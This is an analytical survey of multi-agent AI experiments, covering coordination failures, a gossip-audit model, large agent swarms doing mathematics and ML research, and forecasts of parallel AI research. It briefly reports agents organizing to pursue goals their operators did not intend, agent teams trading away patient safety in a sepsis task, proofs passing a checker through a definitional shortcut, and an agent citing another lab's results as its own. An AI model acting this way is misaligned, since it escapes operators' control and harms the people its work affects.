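Agents that work for different people may have to discover that their interests conflict, whereas traders already know this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios that included a fully booked clinic and a group food order.

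In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the work they completed as a share of the value under the best possible plan.

| | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size.

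Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. The teams seem to have lacked an agent responsible for setting priorities.

The best remedy differed between settings. In the clinic, where 17 to 52 agents sought urgent appointments for their patients, Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions that ruled this out, together with two other instructions, raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

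In the group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before it read a message with another user's request. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they only reran the orders. A written rule against checking out early helped less.

One pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens, and this expense helps explain why tests with hundreds of agents are rare.

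### Predicting when a rule stops working

Wu and Xiao propose a way to predict how a rule will work in a large population without running one. They call it an audit. For each pathway by which a rule can affect behaviour, it asks how often the pathway reaches a decision and how much it then changes that decision:

$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}.$$

$E(N)$ is the rule's total effect in a population of $N$ agents, compared with the same population without the rule. For pathway $j$, $q_j$ is the share of decisions it reaches and $\Delta_j$ is the average change in those decisions. Researchers can often work out $q_j$ from the program's code and measure $\Delta_j$ by testing one agent at a time.

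In a simulation with gossip, for example, agents meet in random pairs and choose whether to give their partner something. An agent that receives nothing tells four others, who may then refuse to give when they meet the offender. Those four make up most of a group of five but less than 0.1% of a group of 5,000.

Wu and Xiao tested this with rule-based agents in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Agents normally give 65% of the time on average. An agent that has heard a report about its current partner gives at a fifth of its usual rate, so each report that reaches a decision lowers the chance of giving by $0.65 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. Multiplying 0.52 by the share of decisions that reports reach reproduces the measured effects.

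| | Decisions reached ($q$) | $q \times (-0.52)$ | Measured effect on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record, up to 1,000 agents | About 0.93 | −0.48 | About −0.48 |

The agents responded to a report in the same way at every population size. Gossip stopped working as the population grew because reports hardly ever reached the agents that needed them, and a record visible to everyone solved that problem. But punishment only reduced giving throughout, because these agents never learn to behave better. A public record therefore kept its influence in a large population, but the test doesn't show that this influence is beneficial.

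In large groups, the share of decisions that gossip reaches is roughly

$$q \approx \frac{k f \tau}{N-1},$$

where $k$ is how often an agent refuses to give, $f$ is the number of listeners and $\tau$ is the number of rounds for which they remember. With $k = 0.35$, $f = 4$ and $\tau = 10$, the formula gives 0.014 for 1,000 agents, close to the measured 0.013. For 5,000 it gives 0.003.

The population at which gossip fails should therefore grow in proportion to $f \times \tau$, and it did in simulations where agents could hold any number of reports. Gossip failed at about 63 agents both when reports went to six agents who remembered them for ten rounds and when they went to three who remembered them for twenty. An earlier test, in which agents could hold only 20 reports, did not fit the prediction. Wu and Xiao suggest that new reports pushed out old ones, but they changed two things before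 the successful test, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The formula also assumes that listeners don't pass reports on. If they did, gossip could spread like the errors discussed earlier and still reach a large population.

In other rule-based tests, repaying partners for how they behaved last time sustained cooperation in groups of 20 agents but not in groups of 40. Over 50 rounds of random pairing, two given agents meet an average of 2.6 times in a group of 20 and 1.3 times in a group of 40. Keeping partners fixed restored cooperation. On a ring where agents dealt only with their neighbours, a minority of cooperators survived at every group size from 10 to 100,000.

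### Language models at 8 and 64

The evidence from language models is much more limited. Most of it comes from about 6,600 separate model calls, including the donation tests described earlier. Wu and Xiao also ran complete societies of 8 and 64 agents. A program delivered the reports, and one scripted agent always refused to give.

In the group of 8, reports led to ten punishments, some of which set off others. In the group of 64, no report was available for any of the 945 decisions. This fits the prediction, but the group had only one offender, so there was also little to report. A population with many offenders could produce a different result.

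The wording of a report can matter as much as how widely it spreads. The researchers told single agents that 1, 5 or 25 of the 40, 200 or 1,000 participants in a study had complained about their partner. Some prompts gave only the count, while others added the percentage. The table shows how often agents still gave after 25 complaints.

| Model and wording | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
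|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, count and percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, count | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, count and percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

When prompts gave only the number of complaints, the stated population had no consistent effect. When they gave percentages, agents became more forgiving as the stated population grew, because 25 complaints are 62.5% of 40 participants but only 2.5% of 1,000. A public record that displays percentages could therefore become less effective in a large society even if every agent reads it. However, the 1,000 participants were only described in the prompt, not simulated. The count prompts also used milder language, so the count and percentage rows for one model are not directly comparable.

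### Effects of size that aren't real

Some apparent effects of population size come from how researchers measure the outcome. Suppose each agent independently follows a rule 99% of the time. The chance that everyone follows it is $0.99^N$, which is 90% for ten agents, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. A study that reports only whether the whole group complied would show compliance collapsing as the population grows, even though each agent is still just as likely to follow the rule.

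Stopping every run after the same number of rounds can also make a rule look as if it failed when a large group needed more rounds to settle. Agents that know which round is the last may stop cooperating in it, so Wu and Xiao exclude that round or report it separately.

A rule can also appear useless at every population size because there is nothing for it to correct. In Wu and Xiao's full donation games, nearly all agents gave in every round but the last, even when the researchers changed the costs and benefits. Punishment was never used, so the researchers needed a scripted offender.

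Changes in record-keeping are another source of error. Public data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, contain only four revisions by reviewers to their reviews for 2026, compared with thousands in neighbouring years, because the organisers froze editing after a security incident and restored earlier versions of the reviews.

The audit's record is mixed. It correctly predicted all twenty results in an outside library of simple game-playing programs, but these programs are deterministic, so this mainly confirmed the calculation. For another published model, it put the point of failure at less than half the true population size. Twelve of Wu and Xiao's preplanned tests failed, were inconclusive or used inadequate criteria. One failed because they wrongly expected Sonnet 5 to ignore the population size in percentage reports. The audit is better suited to choosing which population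 sizes to test than to replacing the tests.

### What emerged, and at what size

Agents wrote some of the rules in these studies, but researchers supplied the means of making and enforcing them.

| Institution | Supplied by researchers | Left to agents | Largest population tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing laws | Voting, automatic enforcement, what laws may change | The laws | 5 language-model agents |
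| Town constitution | First constitution, town hall, 70% threshold | New articles | 10 language-model agents |
| Market rules | All five sets | Offers | 8 language-model agents |
| Punishment after reports | Proof and penalties | Whether to report | 10 language-model agents |
| Team lead | The role and its instructions | Which jobs to favour | 16 language-model agents plus the lead |
| Gossip | Who hears a report, and for how long | Whether to punish | 64 language-model agents, 1,000 rule-based |
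| Public record of conduct | The record and the response to it | Nothing | 1,000 rule-based agents |
| Dealing only with neighbours | The network and the rule for copying neighbours | Nothing | 100,000 rule-based agents |

The clearest candidates for emergence are the 32 articles in the Claude town and the laws for the lake, since no prompt specified their content. But the agents still worked within a legislature that someone else had built, as did the agents who voted on the tax law in *Project Sid*.

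None of these studies tested a rule for sustaining cooperation among more than 100 language-model agents. The closest case is the song experiment described earlier, in which 720 agents could see a public count of recommendations. The count reached nearly all of them, as expected from the audit, but it led to herding.

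## Late 2026: thousands of agents put to research

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a mathematical problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. This is the strongest evidence so far that a very large population of agents can produce research, but OpenAI has not reported an attempt with fewer agents, so it is weaker evidence that the solution required so many.

### Two problems about fluids

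The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

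OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents answered a question about each.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | About 50 hours | 88 hours |
| Result | A singularity can form with no outside force | A singularity can form under a smooth outside force |

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

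The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed singularities by combining infinitely many layers of fluid motion. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

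According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the progress he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had made on closely related problems and adopted their method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release.

### How OpenAI organized the agents

OpenAI started on 1 September with all the open Millennium problems and several easier ones, including the Euler problem. It divided the agents into groups of different sizes and let them send messages within their group. Two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem ask for a proof that solutions always stay smooth, and the other two ask for a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave these opposing goals to separate groups so that it didn't have to guess the answer.

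The solution to Euler led OpenAI's researchers to consider Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and included the Euler solution in their prompts. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

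The 88 hours began with the launch of the first agents. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so the work that built on it lasted at most about 38.

This arrangement avoids some of the failures described in earlier sections. Groups that can't read one another's messages can't all follow the same early mistake, and good ideas can still spread in a later exchange. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step even if thousands of agents accept it, much as a faulty program fails its tests in the large coding projects that many agents now carry out together.

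The researchers set up the groups, assigned the versions, moved the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas, so none of this was emergent. A division of labour may have emerged inside the group of 10,000, but OpenAI doesn't describe how those agents shared out the work.

### About 270 messages per agent

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output in solving Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that is

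$$\frac{2{,}700{,}000}{10{,}000} = 270 \text{ messages} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{130 \text{ billion}}{10{,}000} = 13 \text{ million tokens}$$

per agent. An agent that worked for all 88 hours would have sent a message about every 20 minutes, and one that joined after the Euler solution about every 8. Each message corresponds to some 48,000 tokens of output. Unless the messages were extremely long, agents spent most of their output on their own work rather than on talking to one another.

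These are rough averages. The totals may include other groups that worked on Navier–Stokes, and some agents probably sent far more messages than others. The totals also don't show who received the messages. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if every message had gone to a single recipient, at most about 5% of pairs could have communicated directly. If messages were posted to the whole group, each could have reached everyone. Either way, the agents communicated far more than those on Moltbook, where most questions went unanswered.

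Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

### The smaller run that nobody tried

The two runs can't show the effect of population size. Navier–Stokes was a different problem, the agents working on it could build on the Euler solution, and OpenAI switched them to a further trained version of the model partway through. A fair test would use the same model and prompts with 100 or 1,000 agents. A separate test would run 10,000 agents that can't message each other, to find out whether communication helped.

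Isolated agents might have done surprisingly well, because more agents make more attempts even without contact, as in the earlier example of finding items. Suppose that a single agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof by itself. The chance that at least one of $N$ isolated agents finds it is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^N,$$

which is 5% for 100 agents and 99% for 10,000. Nobody knows the true chance for a single agent, and it may have been practically zero. The researchers' decision to pass insights between groups suggests that they thought contact would help, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

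Important mathematics doesn't always take thousands of agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a result from the previous month, when an Anthropic model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. It used about sixty subagents, which are agents started by another agent. Its mathematical writing came to roughly 31 million tokens, as much as two or three agents in the Navier–Stokes run produced on average.

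### Research City

In July 2026, the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI tests mentioned earlier organized themselves within days, with coordinators and a division of labour, to pursue goals their operators did not intend. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) take this as a sign that a large population of agents will organize itself whether or not its designers want it to. They argue that designers should therefore supply the organization, and built Research City to try this out.

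The society's institutions imitate those of human science. A few hundred lead investigators belong to labs, keep their identity and memory across projects, and compete for a shared supply of computing credit. A human "mayor" controls the supply and publishes calls for proposals, each with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each investigator in an invited lab either writes a proposal or declines with an argument against doing the work.

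Three AI judges then score every proposal, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is worth the risk. The best proposals receive grants, and each winning investigator directs about a hundred agents that carry out the project. Other investigators can apply for credit to repeat or refute the results.

Labs have filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens have become projects. The stated population of about ten thousand researchers includes every agent that has ever done research in the city, so the number active at any one time may have been much smaller. The number of lead investigators, a few hundred, is a better measure of how many agents the calls and reviews govern.

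### A 30% saving that the labs dispute

The mayor first asked for a way to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but did not specify a technique. The labs read the literature and chose "growth", in which researchers train a small model and then enlarge it instead of training a large one from scratch.

One lab found a small benefit but couldn't decide whether to count the computing used to train the small model. In response to a later call, another lab offered to rebuild the experiment and count all of that computing. It reported 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It estimated that growing a model reached the same quality as ordinary training with about 30% less computing.

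The lab trained three models with each method, and the differences among the models trained from scratch were almost a hundred times smaller than the gap between the methods. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in that experiment. But several other labs tested the same claim, and their results did not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet.

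The labs had never exchanged messages, so they couldn't have talked one another into a shared conclusion, and their disagreement is a good sign in that respect. It also means that the 30% is one lab's claim rather than a finding of the whole city.

It is hard to tell how much the institutions contributed. No prompt named growth, but agents reading the same literature might have chosen it independently. The mayor also wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so a human helped to narrow the subject. Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to know in advance that accounting was the problem, while their system could fund the lab that pointed it out. This is untested, since they have not yet compared Research City with a central planner, or with agents without institutions, using the same amount of computing.

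In an experiment with 16 agents, a system of lead investigators, review panels and reputation produced more novel and better findings than independent agents did with the same budget. It is unknown whether the advantage would persist among thousands of agents.

The institutions have also had problems. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, because writing one takes an agent so little effort. On a 100-point scale, the judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did, which could mean that bold proposals are rare or that the judge is too strict. The labs had separate identities and memories, but they shared computers and a list of the jobs on them. In one project, an agent looked through that list, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

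### Thousands of subagents on one machine

Gusev and Bernal Neira organized their agents far less and spent far less money. They gave commercial coding agents a research area and access to papers and software, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. The areas ranged from a single topic in quantum computing to a whole branch of optimization theory. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. The agents chose the problems, started subagents and had a fresh agent review every result.

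All of this ran on one machine with $800 a month in subscriptions. Four weeks of the same use would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices. Thousands of subagents took part in total, but nobody counted them exactly or recorded how many worked at once. Many may never have exchanged a message, so the total is a poor measure of the size of any society among them.

Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Some drafts claim to settle published conjectures, but most make the small advances typical of their fields. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, so the number of papers does not show how much the agents discovered.

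Computer-checked proofs can shorten this work, but someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the claim in the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another research swarm from 2026 in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. They haven't yet compared the Lean statements in their own collection with the drafts.

After spending months building tools to direct agents, they also concluded that the added structure mostly got in the way. Asaria and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, expecting agents without institutions to duplicate effort and follow one another. Neither team ran the same task with and without that structure, so the newer models could explain the swarm's success as well as the lack of structure could.

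### Controlled tests with small teams

Two other projects do include comparisons, but with far fewer agents. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested teams that reorganize themselves during a project. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used Station, a simulated research community.

| Project | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 at once | None |
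| Research City | About 10,000 over its life | None yet |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira | Thousands in total | None |
| AutoScientists | 9 at once | A single agent and isolated agents, with equal experimental budgets |
| Station | 6 at once | Other research systems, with at least similar experiment time |

AutoScientists normally uses three analyst agents to propose experiments and six other agents to run them. All use Claude Sonnet 4.6. They can read a shared record of results, failures and the best program so far, and they criticize proposals before using computing time on them. Agents form teams around ideas they consider promising and regroup when progress stops, without a central planner to assign the work.

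On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average at the 74th percentile of human entries, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch, a single-agent system. Both had the same computing budget for experiments, but the team used more language-model tokens.

In another task, the agents adjusted the training of a small language model to reduce its prediction error, measured in bits per byte. The team got the error down to about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. But after 50 experiments each, the team had reached 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the single agent continued to 83 experiments, it reached 0.9773.

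The team did better than the single agent at improving a program that was already good. It started from its own result after 50 experiments and made seven accepted changes in 93 more, although one of these only remeasured the starting point. The single agent started from the same program and found no improvement in 100 attempts.

### What sharing added

Gao and colleagues also ran a baseline with isolated agents, which the larger projects lack. Each agent kept its own record and couldn't see what the others had tried.

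| Task and measure | Isolated agents | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

The full team won every time, but each figure in the table comes from a single run. On the heart-channel task, three runs of the full team averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score. The result for the language model is more reliable because the gap is about eight times the usual variation between runs. Sharing helped there, though the test doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the common record.

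In another test, agents worked on the language-model task in fixed teams. Teams the researchers defined in advance reached 0.9833, and teams the agents formed themselves reached 0.9806. Even the exact teams from the successful full run reached only 0.9794 when agents couldn't regroup later. Regrouping therefore seems to have added to the benefit of the initial teams, although each of these results also came from a single run.

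More agents did not reliably help.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Protein binding to a virus (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The best number of agents differed between tasks, but it was never fourteen. On the virus task, each increase in the number of agents made the result worse. Three runs of that task with nine agents gave similar scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the results for two agents and nine.

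This doesn't imply that OpenAI should have used nine agents. In these tests, a larger team shared a limited budget for experiments, so extra agents mainly added opinions about what to try. OpenAI's larger population also had far more computing for its own work. Larger teams can also save time. The researchers project that nine agents working fully in parallel would finish the language-model task in about 8 rounds, compared with 26 for two.

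### Rediscovering published findings

Agents in AutoScientists can use a task's score to check whether a change worked, but much research has no such score. To test agents on this kind of research, Du and Chung chose three recent machine-learning papers and gave Station's agents, which had no internet access, the research questions and materials but not the findings. One question was whether an AI trained to play a box-pushing puzzle makes internal plans.

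Six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked in Station at any one time. The agents doing research chose their own directions, ran experiments and could publish papers for one another to read. A Supervisor agent made them keep to a chosen direction for a while, and the system regularly prompted them to assess whether their work was worthwhile. The researchers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many appeared in Station's final report with supporting evidence.

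| System | Findings recovered |
|---|---|
| Station | 62.7% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2, where a lead agent delegates to others | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, with three different models | 14.4% to 20.6% |

The figures average three runs on each of the three papers. At least one of these papers came out before some of the models were finished, so those models could have learned about it in training. That is unlikely to explain the difference, because the other systems used some or all of the same models and recovered much less. The scoring also required experimental evidence, so remembering a finding was not enough.

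Station's large lead doesn't prove that independent agents do better than centrally controlled ones, because the systems also differed in their mix of models and their research procedures. Du and Chung explicitly decline to attribute the lead to decentralization. When they removed the Supervisor and the regular self-assessment, recovery on the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still far above the other systems' 6% to 19%, so those two features explain only part of the lead.

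After a third of its running time, Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings on average, almost as much as at the end. The agents tended to miss results that required building on an earlier discovery. In the puzzle study, for instance, they found signs of planning but didn't discover that the AI plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

Scoring agents against a list of published findings gives no credit for discoveries that the original researchers missed, so Du and Chung also asked an author of the puzzle paper to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that went beyond it. The author gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, because they concentrated on small details that would reveal little about how the AI plans.

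## What social simulations can and cannot show about AI research organizations

Simulated societies are one possible source of evidence about the largest research runs, which have no smaller runs to compare them with. Agents in these societies follow majorities, repeat one another's mistakes and use up shared resources. Ten thousand research agents might do the same, but the simulations support that inference only if whatever caused the behaviour in them is also present in the research collective.

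| Difference | Most social simulations | Research collective | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Agents serve themselves, a character or an owner | All agents work on one problem or programme | Weakens it for failures caused by rivalry |
| Checkable output | Often only agreement or popularity | A proof checker or test score, for some tasks | Weakens it where a reliable check exists |
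| Roles | Agents choose a role or play a character | Designers usually assign the main roles | Could go either way |
| Density of interaction | From almost none to a full list of everyone's choices | Designers choose who can contact whom | Weakens it unless the densities match |
| Compute for experiments | Agents mostly talk, which needs only model calls | Ideas compete for scarce machine time | Leaves a major constraint untested |
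| Generation of model | Often GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | Usually the newest available | Weakens it for failures of ability |

Agents that empty a simulated lake are competing for fish, whereas agents trying to prove the same theorem all benefit when one of them finds a step. Research agents can still compete for the resources to test ideas, as labs in Research City do for computing credit. Most simulated villagers never have to choose which experiments to run, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a research collective would choose.

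The age of the models matters too. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, while a capability lasts because later models add to it. This is a good reason to discount old failures of ability, such as losing count of a long list, but it is less convincing for failures caused by how a group divides its work, which can persist or even grow in more capable models.

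### How forecasts count parallel researchers

Forecasts of AI progress usually leave out group behaviour and reduce the population to a number. Ord traces the standard equation to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model. With $N$ researchers it reads

$$\dot{A} = \delta N^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent $\lambda$ is the "stepping on toes" discount for duplication and poor coordination. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers at $\lambda = 1$ and four times as many at $\lambda = 0.5$.

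Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets the exponent $\lambda$ to 0.6, but states in a footnote, "We're not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter." It then halves the exponent to 0.3 because it attributes half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments, and assumes that compute for experiments stays fixed.

One of its examples replaces each human researcher with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast. The extra copies multiply the rate of progress by $30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$ and the extra speed multiplies it by $30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$, so 900 times as much labour raises the rate of progress about 15 times.

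*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* lets the exponent relating workforce size to progress fall as the workforce grows. Its thought experiment roughly corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Progress increases about threefold over each range, although the workforce grows fivefold in the first and fiftyfold in the second. These exponents are assumptions built into the comparison, not measurements from companies.

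| Exponent | 10,000 copies compared with one | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 times the rate | Forethought, with experiment compute fixed; *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, above 4,000 workers |
| 0.4 | 40 times | Some forecasters in online discussions, as a severe penalty |
| 0.6 | 250 times | Forethought, before allowing for experiments |
| 0.7 | 630 times | *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, from 800 to 4,000 workers |

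With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the same 10,000 copies produce sixteen times as much. An exponent that is plausible for one range of sizes may also be implausible for another. At 0.4, growing from 100 researchers to 1,000 speeds up progress 2.5 times, which seems reasonable. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers are only 16 times as fast as one, which is hard to believe of a whole company.

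The numbers in other forecasts are no firmer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes $\lambda$ as a possible penalty of at most 1, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the returns to research effort are hard to estimate well. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), extra coding labour matters less as a project runs short of compute for experiments, so skill at choosing experiments becomes more important. Many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

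The past growth of AI software can suggest whether progress would accelerate after full automation, but it can't show how much parallel researchers get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, $r$, where a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate. In Forethought's version, $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the share of progress due to thinking and $\lambda$ reflects interference between parallel researchers. If $\alpha = 0.5$, then $r = 1.2$ both when $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$ and when $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.125$.

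In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that no constant exponent can hold for arbitrarily many researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of design and testing. Trammell's second limit is "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results.

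If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen. Trammell expects automation to bring one large jump in coordination, since AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Researchers have barely studied how far such tools can keep up after that.

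### No exponent from a simulated town

To estimate $\lambda$, someone has to measure the rate of progress $R$ at two population sizes:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(R_2/R_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

Social simulations record votes, trades, friendships and conversions, but not research progress, so they provide no value of $R$ for the formula, even when they vary the population. The critical group size, for instance, concerns agreement, which can help or harm research.

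Small research teams come closer, but even their results are ambiguous. In AutoScientists, the projected number of rounds falls from 26 with two agents to 8 with nine, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.8$ for speed, but the final result was no better. Speed can therefore scale well with the number of agents while the quality of the results stays the same or falls. There is also no reason to expect a value measured between two and nine agents to hold for ten thousand.

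### Crowding on the same ideas

Social simulations can still suggest what might lower $\lambda$. If copies of a model tend to make similar choices in a game, they may also choose similar research projects. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this with 219,655 AI-generated research ideas from 155 areas, using five language models and five ways of generating ideas, from a single prompt to discussions among several agents. Each attempt started with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new.

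For the $n$ ideas in a research area, they measured breadth as the average distance between pairs of meaning vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$:

$$B = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left[1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\right].$$

The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, which was 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for an equal number of human papers. They were less varied in all of the 12 scientific fields except mathematics. They were also closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers.

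Using several models would help only partly, because ideas from two different models were still closer together than two human papers, at an average distance of 0.570. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the smaller open-weight models.

In Agent Laboratory, agents with different roles discuss proposals. Of the five methods, it produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers, but also the least varied ones. Discussion may have led separate groups away from the literature in similar directions, but the methods also used different prompts, which could explain the result.

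The comparison with later human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had to build on the five papers they received, whereas a human paper can cite another for a minor technical point and be about something else. The breadth result is more convincing, but 7.5% is a modest difference. Asaria and colleagues cite a more extreme result, in which only about 5% of 4,000 ideas from language models were not duplicates.

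Neither figure measures what would happen in a collective. Each of Tang and Yang's attempts ran without access to the others' ideas, so the attempts resemble isolated agents. A shared list of projects might reduce duplication, or it might draw more agents to projects that are already popular, as happened with the song recommendations.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Conformity could also carry over to research, since a lab's agents may see one another's untested opinions. There is more direct evidence about another group problem, unclear responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents were trying to complete a shared task, and none had a reason to undermine the others.

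On one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared how a single agent and a team handled this conflict, running most combinations of model and setup about 30 times.

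The team had a project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams by 1 to 5 percentage points with the two least capable models, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 59 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested.

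The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams behave more like single agents, and results on one task poorly predicted results on the other.

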